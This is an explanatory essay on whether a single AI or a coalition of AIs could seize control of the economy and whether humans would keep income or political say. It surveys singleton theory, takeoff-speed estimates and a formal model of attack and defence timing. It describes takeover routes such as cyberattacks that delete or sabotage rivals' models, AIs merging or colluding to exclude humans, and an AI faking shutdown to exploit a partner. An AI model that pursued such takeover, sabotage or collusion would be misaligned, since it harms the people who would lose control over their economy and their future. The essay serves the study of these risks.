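# Would a single AI or a coalition of AIs take control of the economy, and could humans keep a stake?

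## The claim and the terms it uses

AI systems already do some paid work, and many researchers expect them to do most of it eventually. People disagree about who would then be in charge. Some writers believe that one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, would take control, that no law would stop it, and that humans could not count on keeping anything. Others expect many AIs to keep one another in check, or think that even a dominant AI would have reasons to leave human property alone. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have debated versions of this question since the early 2000s, but for most of that time no AI was capable enough to test their ideas on.

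The argument is mostly about AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools (a web browser, a code editor, a payment account) with little supervision. At the end of 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies run them individually and in large teams, and at the leading AI developers they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. No public system is yet a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Today's systems also can't remake themselves overnight. Beren Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that they produce at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months.

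### Four steps

Stated in full, the claim runs as follows:

1. AIs come to do most economic work.
2. One AI, or a coalition of AIs, becomes able to impose its aims on everybody else.
3. It does so, and the law does not stop it.
4. Humans are outside the winning group and keep no lasting share in what the economy produces or in how it is run.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones happen. AIs might do nearly all the work but be owned by thousands of competing firms, none strong enough to dictate to the rest. An AI might be able to take control but not want to, or governments with their own AIs might stop it. An AI that did take control might care about people. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 41 percent chance.

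That figure is the chance of only one route to AI control of the economy. An AI could also gain the means to impose its aims while humans still did most of the work, for instance by breaking into the computers of every rival developer. Humans could lose control without any seizure of power, as AIs replaced them step by step, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Or humans could deliberately place AIs in positions of final control, which is called a handover.

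### The vocabulary

Much of the worry is about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what its developers or the people it affects want.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, with no rival able to check it | A world republic that can enforce its laws everywhere |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to let its holder take complete control if it chooses | An AI that could disable every rival's computers before anyone responded |
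| Unipolar outcome | A future in which one power dominates | One AI directs all the major ports, banks and armies |
| Multipolar outcome | A future with several powers, none of which can remove the others | Five AIs with different owners compete and trade for decades |
| Coalition | A group of agents that act together against outsiders while keeping separate aims | Two AIs leave each other's data centres alone and seize everyone else's |
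| Takeover | The seizure of lasting control by AIs against the will of the humans who held it | AIs lock a government out of its own systems for good |
| Stake | A lasting human claim on the AI economy's output, or a lasting say in how it is run | Shares that keep paying, or a vote that can still change the rules |

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes unipolar and multipolar as two ends of a range. At one end, a single system under one global authority keeps order through surveillance, and at the other, a great many AIs and humans coexist. Millidge places an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing AIs between these extremes. The number of actors affects how the question can be studied, since game theory can handle a few players directly, while a huge population calls for the tools of economics and evolutionary theory.

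### Where the idea came from

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), based on remarks he first published in 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a singleton as having two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as well as a friendly superintelligence, and he allowed for a singleton whose inhabitants pursue separate goals and elect the people who run it. He also counted a case with no central body, in which every advanced society adopts the same self-enforcing moral code. A commenter under the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* objected that, under such a broad definition, the world is already a singleton. The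 objection has some merit if a shared moral code is enough, but it fails if a singleton must have the two powers, because no present government or treaty body can stop every threat to its own supremacy. Under Bostrom's definition, humans could belong to a singleton or even run it, so its arrival would not by itself exclude them.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and he saw a breakthrough in AI as only one possible route. He also recognised that a badly run state may fall behind its neighbours or lose people to emigration, and that a singleton would face neither pressure because it has no neighbours.

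Whether AI could get there suddenly was the subject of a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later published as a book. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to make a fast, local jump in ability, which he called "FOOM". By fast he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, according to the definition that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes. (The current term for runaway progress in which AIs improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips is a software intelligence explosion.)

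Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that an AI that went from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, partly to speed up its own work. Engelbart had more foresight than almost anyone, but Hanson argued that his team did not take over the world because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that an AI's growth would happen in stages, some of them lasting years, and that his argument would hold even if FOOM took two years.

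They also disagreed about what a winner would do with its lead. Yudkowsky proposed that an unfriendly AI with a decisive first-mover advantage would compare gaining 10 units of value by sharing technology and trading with gaining 1,000 by taking over the universe. Hanson thought this assumed what it was supposed to show. He argued that most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much, and that a technological race turns into total war when enough of the participants expect it to. Yudkowsky replied that AI progress probably contains "upward cliffs", so somebody will one day be able to take over, regardless of what anyone expected.

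Yudkowsky's numbers are illustrations, and whether a takeover is worth trying depends heavily on them. If a successful takeover is worth 1,000 to the AI, peaceful trade is worth 10, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, then a takeover is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above 1 percent. If peaceful trade is worth 900 instead, the chance has to be above 90 percent.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) linked the speed of progress to the prospect of a singleton, because faster progress makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. In Katja Grace's summary (KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*), a project gains this advantage if its lead over its rivals is big enough, and faster progress widens the lead. A project that starts slightly behind may be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic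 advantage* entry notes that the level of technology required also changes over time, since a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone has such an advantage. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether the United States had one in 1945. One thought it could have dominated the world by using its first atom bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. If people still disagree about this decades later, an AI may also be unsure whether it has such an advantage.

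Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a section to Grace's post, doubted that a small group would ever get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and that a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump. One reader objected that an AI need not outproduce the world if it can capture the right part of it, such as the armies. Christiano thought it likelier that an economically dominant firm would have its assets confiscated by force than that it would get away with stealing everyone else's.

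PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* makes the most explicit prediction about the first mover, which is that the first superintelligence able to take over the world probably will. PauseAI, a group that opposes building superintelligence, reasons that control over the world helps with almost any goal because it brings resources and keeps others from interfering. Since the winner can also block all later attempts, PauseAI expects a rational superintelligence to try as soon as it is able. It grants that not every such system would try, but answers that a takeover only has to happen once.

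That answer supports a weaker conclusion, that some system will eventually try to take control. If one system in ten were inclined to try, the first capable one would probably hold back, and it might then use its lead to stop the rest, which PauseAI itself mentions as a possible defence. Predicting that the first capable system will try requires believing that nearly any set of goals would give a system reason to take control, including the goals its developers tried to give it.

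### What counts as one AI

A single AI model runs as thousands of copies at once, each on its own task and often for different customers. The phrase "the first AI" to take control is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether those copies count as one AI or thousands. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat any quantity of powerful thinking machinery as a single AI so long as it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By their definition, copies that all work toward the same end are parts of one AI. The definition appears in a footnote to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

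Their test depends on what the copies do, and the code may not show how many AIs there are. If two rival manufacturers use copies of the same model to bid against each other for a factory site, there are two AIs by this test, even though the software is identical. If two quite different models build a joint successor to represent the aims of both, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, that successor is one AI.

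Many arguments for takeover assume that copies of an AI will cooperate. PauseAI lists copies' ability to share a single goal among the advantages of AI. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* explicitly assumes that agents with the same utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) will coordinate well enough to count as one. But identical copies may have different aims. If each copy aims to finish its own task or keep itself running, each aim concerns a different copy, and two copies can compete for the same chip. Copies may also be divided by who controls them. Grace notes that the copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity without forming a strategic unit, because different parties control them, and she adds that this is the usual result when a technology spreads.

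Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the question of whether there is one AI or many is more semantic than substantive. That may well be true for someone facing a united front of AIs, but the question matters more to anyone hoping to join the winning group. An outsider can sometimes bargain with one member of a coalition, because the members keep their own aims, but has no such opening with a system that never competes with itself. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, is mainly about a model of attack, defence and head starts, but it also makes the comparison with small states, which often gain influence through multilateral coalitions.

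### Income and political say

A human stake in the economy can be income, meaning a lasting claim on part of what the economy produces, or political say, meaning a lasting part in deciding how it is run. People can have one without the other. An AI government might pay people a generous pension that they have no power to raise, or to defend if the government decides to cut it. Voters who own nothing, and whose labour nobody wants to buy, can still tax the AI economy as long as the AIs running it obey the tax law.

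*Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading-group series as Grace's post, describes what might happen to income in a multipolar world. In its scenario, cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, there is little regulation, and the law strongly protects property. Wages then fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live on. Capital earns all the income, and humans who own capital become very rich. The rest depend on charity or on redistribution secured through their own political influence. The claim that humans keep a stake could therefore be true only of a small class of shareholders.

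A takeover would most threaten the assumption that property is protected. Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that under a singleton, people would own things only at its whim. It could expropriate them, taking their property without consent or payment, and no court could make it give anything back. Even if a singleton stood to gain by promising restraint, people might not believe it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides falls through because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it.

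Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would keep an income or a say in decisions even if many AIs shared power and respected one another's property. They imagine a city whose laws give the big decisions to mice, which choose by running over a board with the options written on it. The mice also own most of the property, which the humans are supposed to use for the mice's benefit. They predict, though not with certainty, that the humans would end up with almost all the real power, and they think one can predict this without knowing how or when it would happen. But the mice did not design the humans and could not read the law that protected them, whereas people are trying to shape the aims of AI systems before those systems have any power. The comparison fits if that effort fails and the gap in ability between AIs and people grows as wide as the one between people and mice, but it fits much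 less well if the gap stays narrow or if the AIs want the economy to keep serving humans.

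## Models of the race between AIs

An AI that wants to shut out its rivals permanently has to act before they can protect themselves. Its chances depend on how long a head start it has and how much ability it gains in that time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein focus on the timing in *The Polarity Problem*, which the Center for AI Safety lists as a draft of 23 May 2023. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. Other researchers have modelled how fast AI could improve itself, which determines how much an AI would gain from a head start.

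### Who can act first

The simplest version of the model has two AIs that both want power and can plan to get it. Each AI's takeoff begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence, and a completed defence stops every later attack.

Suppose takeoff lasts T days, an attack takes A days and a defence takes D days. The second AI starts L days after the first, and L is the lag. The leader can attack on day T + A, and the second AI is safe from day L + T + D. The leader therefore wins if T + A is less than L + T + D, which simplifies to:

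A < L + D

Say an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. With a lag of 5 days, the second AI is safe 25 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, so the attack comes too late and both AIs survive. With a lag of 15 days, the second AI would need 35 days, so the leader wins. The outcome changes at a lag of 10 days.

Takeoff time doesn't affect which AI wins if it is the same for both, because it delays them equally. A takeoff of ten years produces the same winner as one of ten hours, provided the other three times stay the same. Unequal takeoffs can change the result. If the leader's takeoff takes 60 days and the second AI's takes 50, the leader can attack on day 90, but the second AI is safe on day 85 even with a 15-day lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that such differences could arise because aligning an AI with human interests might leave it slightly less capable than an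 unaligned rival.

Bostrom had reached a different conclusion about takeoff in *Superintelligence*. He imagined a project with a six-month lead over its rival. Each project's AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, then three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader's AI is therefore strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before the rival's AI starts driving most of its own improvement. This gap makes no difference in the simple model, because a finished defence works however strong the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the answer could change if the odds of a successful attack depended on relative strength. That assumption seems more realistic, since a defence built by an AI of roughly human ability may not hold against a superintelligence.

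The draft illustrates how to use the model with an example in which one AI wins with a probability of at least 0.92. This result comes almost entirely from the example's assumptions. It supposes that somebody is confident the lag will be a matter of months, while attack and defence take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack. The leader is certain to win if the attack is shorter than the lag or shorter than the defence. This person gives those cases a combined probability of 0.92, of which 0.91 comes from cases where the lag is longer than the attack. In the remaining 0.08, the attack takes longest and either outcome is possible, so 0.92 is a minimum.

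Other inputs reverse the result. If the lag averages 15 units of time, attack averages 30 and defence averages 3, with a small spread around each, the chance that one AI wins is about 0.003.

Nobody has good measurements of these times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, based on cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. If both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can fix them and the attacker's advantage disappears. Two AIs with huge budgets might be in the second situation. Millidge thinks cyber conflict generally favours the defender, especially one with AI security engineers, although he suspects a full superintelligence would be very good at attacking. The lag should shrink as more projects compete, and grow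 if AI ability advances in unpredictable jumps.

### Whether the leader would attack

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a second version of the model, the leader weighs attack against peace much as Yudkowsky's AI weighed takeover against trade, except that a failed attack need not leave it with nothing. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it and peace is worth 50. If failure leaves it with 0, it needs a better than 50 percent chance of success to justify attacking, but if failure leaves it with 45, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect an attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. They add that peace is also risky for the leader, because the rival may later overtake it and attack.

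The second AI may also try to attack first, but to succeed it has to strike before the leader has built a defence, which requires L + A < D. With the times used earlier it has no chance, since 5 + 30 is more than 20. If a defence took 50 days instead, the second AI could win at a lag of 5 days, but only if the leader had not already attacked on day 30. An AI that knows it is behind would usually do better to defend. Still, the threat means the leader can no longer assume that doing nothing is safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the overall result stays much the same, with the leader attacking and the second AI defending.

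Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. An AI that gives itself only a 50 percent chance of being the leader has less reason to expect its attack to work and more reason to fear an attack from someone else, both of which favour defence. Having more rivals also favours defence, because an AI has to defeat all of them to end up alone and has to divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 70 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have about a 17 percent chance of beating them all.

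The model leaves out bargaining. War is costly, so two rational AIs should often prefer to make a deal, and they might merge instead of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that AIs would probably meet two conditions, either of which can make war rational according to the political scientist James Fearon. They think each AI would have secrets about its strength and a reason to bluff, and neither could trust the other to keep a deal, since a leader that has extracted concessions from a weaker rival can still gain by attacking it afterwards. This worry is reasonable if AIs can't inspect each other's code or bind themselves, but nobody knows whether advanced AIs will have that problem.

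They also don't think the model fits a conflict between AIs and humans. Humans don't go through a takeoff, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack.

### How fast AI could improve itself

These models treat the lag as a fixed number of days. But a week's head start matters little if AI improves slowly and a great deal if AI improves a thousandfold in that week. The main attempt to estimate which is more likely uses a quantity called r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

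The report explains r with a simple example in which AIs do all the research and the number of chips never changes. At first there is one AI, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Later doublings need more papers because good ideas become harder to find. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before. Taken literally, this implies infinitely many doublings within eight months.

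When software doubles, the workforce doubles with it, but the total effort required for the next doubling rises by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time between doublings therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, which is less than 1 whenever r is above 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. With r at 3, it takes only 63 percent as long, so if the first doubling took a month, the fifth would take about five days. Physical limits would eventually stop this, because research can't improve software forever on the same chips, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

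Most central estimates of r are around 1 or somewhat above it, and most of the ranges include values on both sides.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | All software progress, with computing power still growing | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | All software progress, with computing power fixed | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
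| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Forethought's figures are best guesses that combine data from several fields with judgement. It raised its estimate because the data don't include improvements in what AI can do at all, and lowered it because past researchers had more computing power each year, which wouldn't happen if the number of chips were fixed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the measures of both research effort and results are very imperfect. Counting researchers, for instance, ignores changes in the average researcher's ability. For computer chess, an older estimate that Forethought cites puts r at 0.8, which would mean that progress gradually dies down.

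The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects to models that treat research labour as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading figure in the field. In his model, AI must both take over a growing share of research tasks (capability) and do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs (efficiency). Research stalls on the tasks that still require humans if only efficiency improves. Capability gains alone spread the same chips across more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

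Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, and that efficiency is right at the threshold. Efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4, which gives his 1.07. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, though he stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. There were no explosions in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and explosions in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would therefore help most. His model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would stop an explosion.

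Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback is today, while humans still do part of the research. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure has been rising. This is compatible with an r above 1, since most estimates of r describe what would happen once AIs did all the research.

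If that happened, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Davidson guesses in his follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

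### What a head start is worth

According to Millidge, an AI can become a singleton only if its capability doubles in much less time than its closest competitor would take to catch up. If both AIs improve at the same steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time). With a three-month lag, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

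Even a factor of 8 is much smaller than the 100-fold jump Christiano thought a very well-funded team would need. If the rest of the world were three months behind, a 100-fold lead would require capability to double about every two weeks. That is far faster than today's progress, but Forethought thinks software could double every few days, or even faster, during an explosion.

The value of r matters most for the leader's advantage, which stays the same under steady growth. The table below adds to Forethought's example a rival that follows exactly the same path three months behind the leader. It treats progress as continuous and shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the rival's.

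| | Month 3, when the rival starts | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows (r about 0.6) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Progress is steady (r = 1) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Progress accelerates (r about 1.7) | 3.1 | 9 | 28 |

The three cases look almost identical when the rival starts. Four months later, the leader is either losing its advantage or almost impossible to catch. A small lead could therefore grow into a decisive one without the leader doing anything to its rival, but only if r is clearly above 1 and stays there long enough.

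Millidge doubts that this will happen, for three main reasons. First, if training a new model takes three to six months, a leader that is three months ahead is at most one generation ahead. Second, chips, power plants and data centres take months or years to build, however clever the AI is. Third, he believes the returns to research are sublinear, because the number of AI researchers has probably grown exponentially while software has improved by a roughly constant percentage each year. He holds this view loosely, and grants that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, as people do.

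His argument about returns is the weakest of the three. A constant percentage improvement each year is exponential growth too, so the outcome depends on whether software grows faster or slower than the research effort behind it. The parameter r measures this comparison, and the evidence doesn't clearly put it below 1. Research gets harder in every field, but this alone doesn't stop an explosion. In earlier work on computer hardware, Davidson found that each doubling of research spending had coincided with about seven halvings in the cost of computing, even though that field needs far more researchers than it used to.

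Training time is a more serious obstacle. Forethought replies that developers can improve a model after its main training, for instance with better tools or further training on particular skills. They can also use efficiency gains to train faster. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can make the next model ten times larger in effective terms and still train it in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure, and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back progress.

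Computing power could be a bigger problem, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may be enough, though, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But a method that predicts one model's performance may not be good enough for finding the next breakthrough, and only the leading companies have the data to settle this.

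Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that even a slow takeoff can give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The formula above supports his argument in principle, because the leader's advantage depends on the lag as much as on the doubling time. A two-year lead with a six-month doubling time makes the leader 16 times as capable as its rival, compared with 8 times for a three-month lead with a one-month doubling time.

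A two-year lead is hard to keep for long enough to use it. In a slow takeoff, rivals have time to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or steal its models. Competitors who buy access to the leader's best AI can also use it to speed up their own research. Governments would have more time to react too, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions slow development as one way states and societies could adapt. Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to treat a slow takeoff as safe, but a slow takeoff probably makes a decisive lead less likely.

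A leader also has to take control before anyone catches up, and some methods are too slow. Millidge considers cyberattacks the fastest. An AI with access to a competitor's computers could delete its models, or plant small errors that quietly ruin its research. A biological attack on the people who work for competitors might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take years, too long for an AI whose rivals are a few months behind. In the terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, these slower methods have an attack time longer than the lag and the defence time combined.

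Human governments could use the same kind of advantage. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that state first. They add that the spread of AI technology could preserve the balance of power.

One AI could come to dominate without a single decisive moment. Millidge notes that a leading AI could grow faster than the others because it has more resources to invest, much as the strongest player in a strategy game tends to pull ahead. Large companies and empires eventually slow down because their members pursue their own interests and communicate badly, but an AI made of many copies might have neither problem. He still expects several AIs to survive in most cases, because the weaker ones can see what is happening and join forces against the leader.

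### Whether several AIs would be safer for humans

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humans should hope that several AIs hold power rather than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. With 20 AIs, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is aligned, assuming each AI's chance is independent of the others.

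The AIs' chances of being aligned probably won't be independent. Leading developers use similar training methods and data, so a flaw in one company's approach is likely to show up elsewhere. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every AI is aligned and a 90 percent chance that none is, and having 20 of them doesn't help. Real AIs would fall somewhere between that case and full independence. More variety would reduce the problem, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it would also make it harder to align every AI with the same method.

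The thought experiment also assumes that a friendly minority of AIs can protect people. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that what matters is whether humans permanently lose power, which many competing AIs could take from them just as one could. If a tenth of the AIs were friendly, they might be able to defend human interests if defence is easy, or if the other nine-tenths need their votes or trade. They would help much less if the unaligned AIs agreed to divide up everything that humans own.

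Humans could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, even if many of those AIs cared about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such a war is likely enough, gambling once on a single AI could be safer.

Competition could also erode any alignment the AIs started with. Millidge describes AIs that spend part of their resources on helping humans and lose ground to others that spend everything on growth. Over time, friendly AIs would become rarer or have to become more selfish to survive. A well-aligned singleton would not face this pressure. How strong this objection is depends on how much it costs to look after humans, because an AI that spends a tiny fraction of its income on them would fall behind only very slowly.

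Having several powers lets people learn from mistakes, and this advantage doesn't depend on the 10 percent figure. If the first powerful AI turns out to be misaligned but can't take over, developers can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Millidge thinks this matters a great deal, because almost nobody solves a hard technical problem on the first attempt. But it only works if others can contain the misaligned AI before it does enormous damage.

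If several powers are safer than one, a closer race has an advantage, because it leaves the leader less time to shut out the rest. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that more AI projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs. They have more confidence in strengthening defence, for example with software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws. In the example with a 30-day attack and a 15-day lag, cutting the defence time from 20 days to 10 would let the second AI survive. The same repairs would also help protect humans from a misaligned AI.

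## Models of coalitions among AIs

Having several AIs instead of one protects humans only if the AIs don't join forces against them. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with each other but not with humans. He and Soares add, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, that it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a group carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense.

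For a coalition of AIs to take control of the economy, AIs must be able to make and keep deals that humans can't join. They must also prefer each other to human partners, which doesn't follow from being able to make such deals.

### How separate AIs could act as one

Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, and Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the drawbacks of each. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company's managers and employees still pursue their own interests, so somebody has to supervise them.

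Dai thought AIs could merge by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own goals, then transferring all their property and information to it. Nobody would need to supervise the new AI, since it would pursue exactly the goal they had agreed on. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI.

Maximizing a weighted average of the AIs' utilities can leave one of them with nothing. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and a kilogram of steel makes equal numbers of either. They agree to merge into one AI that gives their goals weights of 60 and 40 percent. If each AI values every extra item as much as the last, the merged AI gains 0.6 points from a paperclip and 0.4 from a staple, so it makes only paperclips. If each AI's satisfaction instead grows with the logarithm of its total, so that early items matter much more than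 later ones, the merged AI spends 60 percent of the steel on paperclips and 40 percent on staples. AIs that value every item equally would need a different contract, such as fixed shares of the steel.

Merging also requires each AI to check, while the new AI is being built, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, since a rival could display one program and run another. The AIs might build their successor at a site they both monitor, hand over their resources in stages, and then shut themselves down. Handing over resources in stages limits what an AI can gain by cheating at any one point, but the shutdown is still risky because an AI that only pretends to shut down could exploit one that does.

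The joint AI could also have a narrower job, which is to enforce a treaty while the original AIs carry on with their own projects. Researchers sometimes call this a treaty bot. It needs enough power to punish either side, so both have to trust it almost as much as they would trust a full successor. (In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI build a joint AI together.)

AIs that could read each other's minds might not need a third AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that one AI could inspect another for plans to steal from it, instead of guessing from past behaviour. AIs that were too hard to read could redesign themselves to be more legible. The inspector would have to understand what it sees and know that the mind it is shown is the one making the decisions. It would also need some assurance that the other AI won't modify its mind after the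 inspection.

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, doesn't see the point of merging AIs. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he says people talk about it because it sounds cool. Developers can already average the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of two similar models, but nothing guarantees that the result will pursue both models' goals in agreed proportions. Assadi finds simulation more useful. Before going into business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations and see whether they ever commit fraud. AIs could do this with copies of each other, although an AI that hands over a copy also lets its partner practice attacking it.

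Some researchers think AIs could cooperate without communicating. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* explains the idea, though its main argument doesn't depend on it. There are fewer ways to reason well than badly, so superintelligences might come to think alike. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If an AI finds that it would join a conspiracy as long as the others did, it can infer that they would too and join without contacting them.

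Thinking alike would help AIs predict each other, but it wouldn't determine how AIs with different goals divide what they gain. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, also objects that coordination depends mainly on synchronising communication and effort, which no theory of decision-making does by itself. Assadi accepts that an AI could coordinate in this way with someone it knows well enough to simulate, but he doesn't believe it could with a stranger.

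### Why humans might be left out

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't take part in these arrangements. If an AI offered to build a jointly trusted successor with us, we probably couldn't propose a trustworthy design of our own, and we couldn't tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat us. We couldn't rely on mutual inspection either, because people can't reliably read a superintelligence's mind. *A common sense case* adds that people who could verify whether an AI shared their values would already have solved the alignment problem, and would build an aligned AI instead. One of the AIs could teach us how to check, but it would have little reason to share the gains with another party, and it could give us a false method.

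The argument is strong if every advanced AI is misaligned. But if people have even one capable AI they can trust, it could inspect the proposals that they can't assess themselves.

Some AIs might also be left out of a coalition. Assadi notes in *The case for AI property rights* that less sophisticated parties may lack the skill to design a treaty bot or inspect one properly. An AI from two years earlier could be in that position. The coalition might therefore include only strong AIs and exclude many weaker ones along with humans.

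### What could stop AIs from making a deal

Assadi's main objection to perfect cooperation among AIs is that rationality alone doesn't guarantee it, because private information and commitment problems can still prevent it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used the same two obstacles from bargaining theory to explain why AIs might fight each other.

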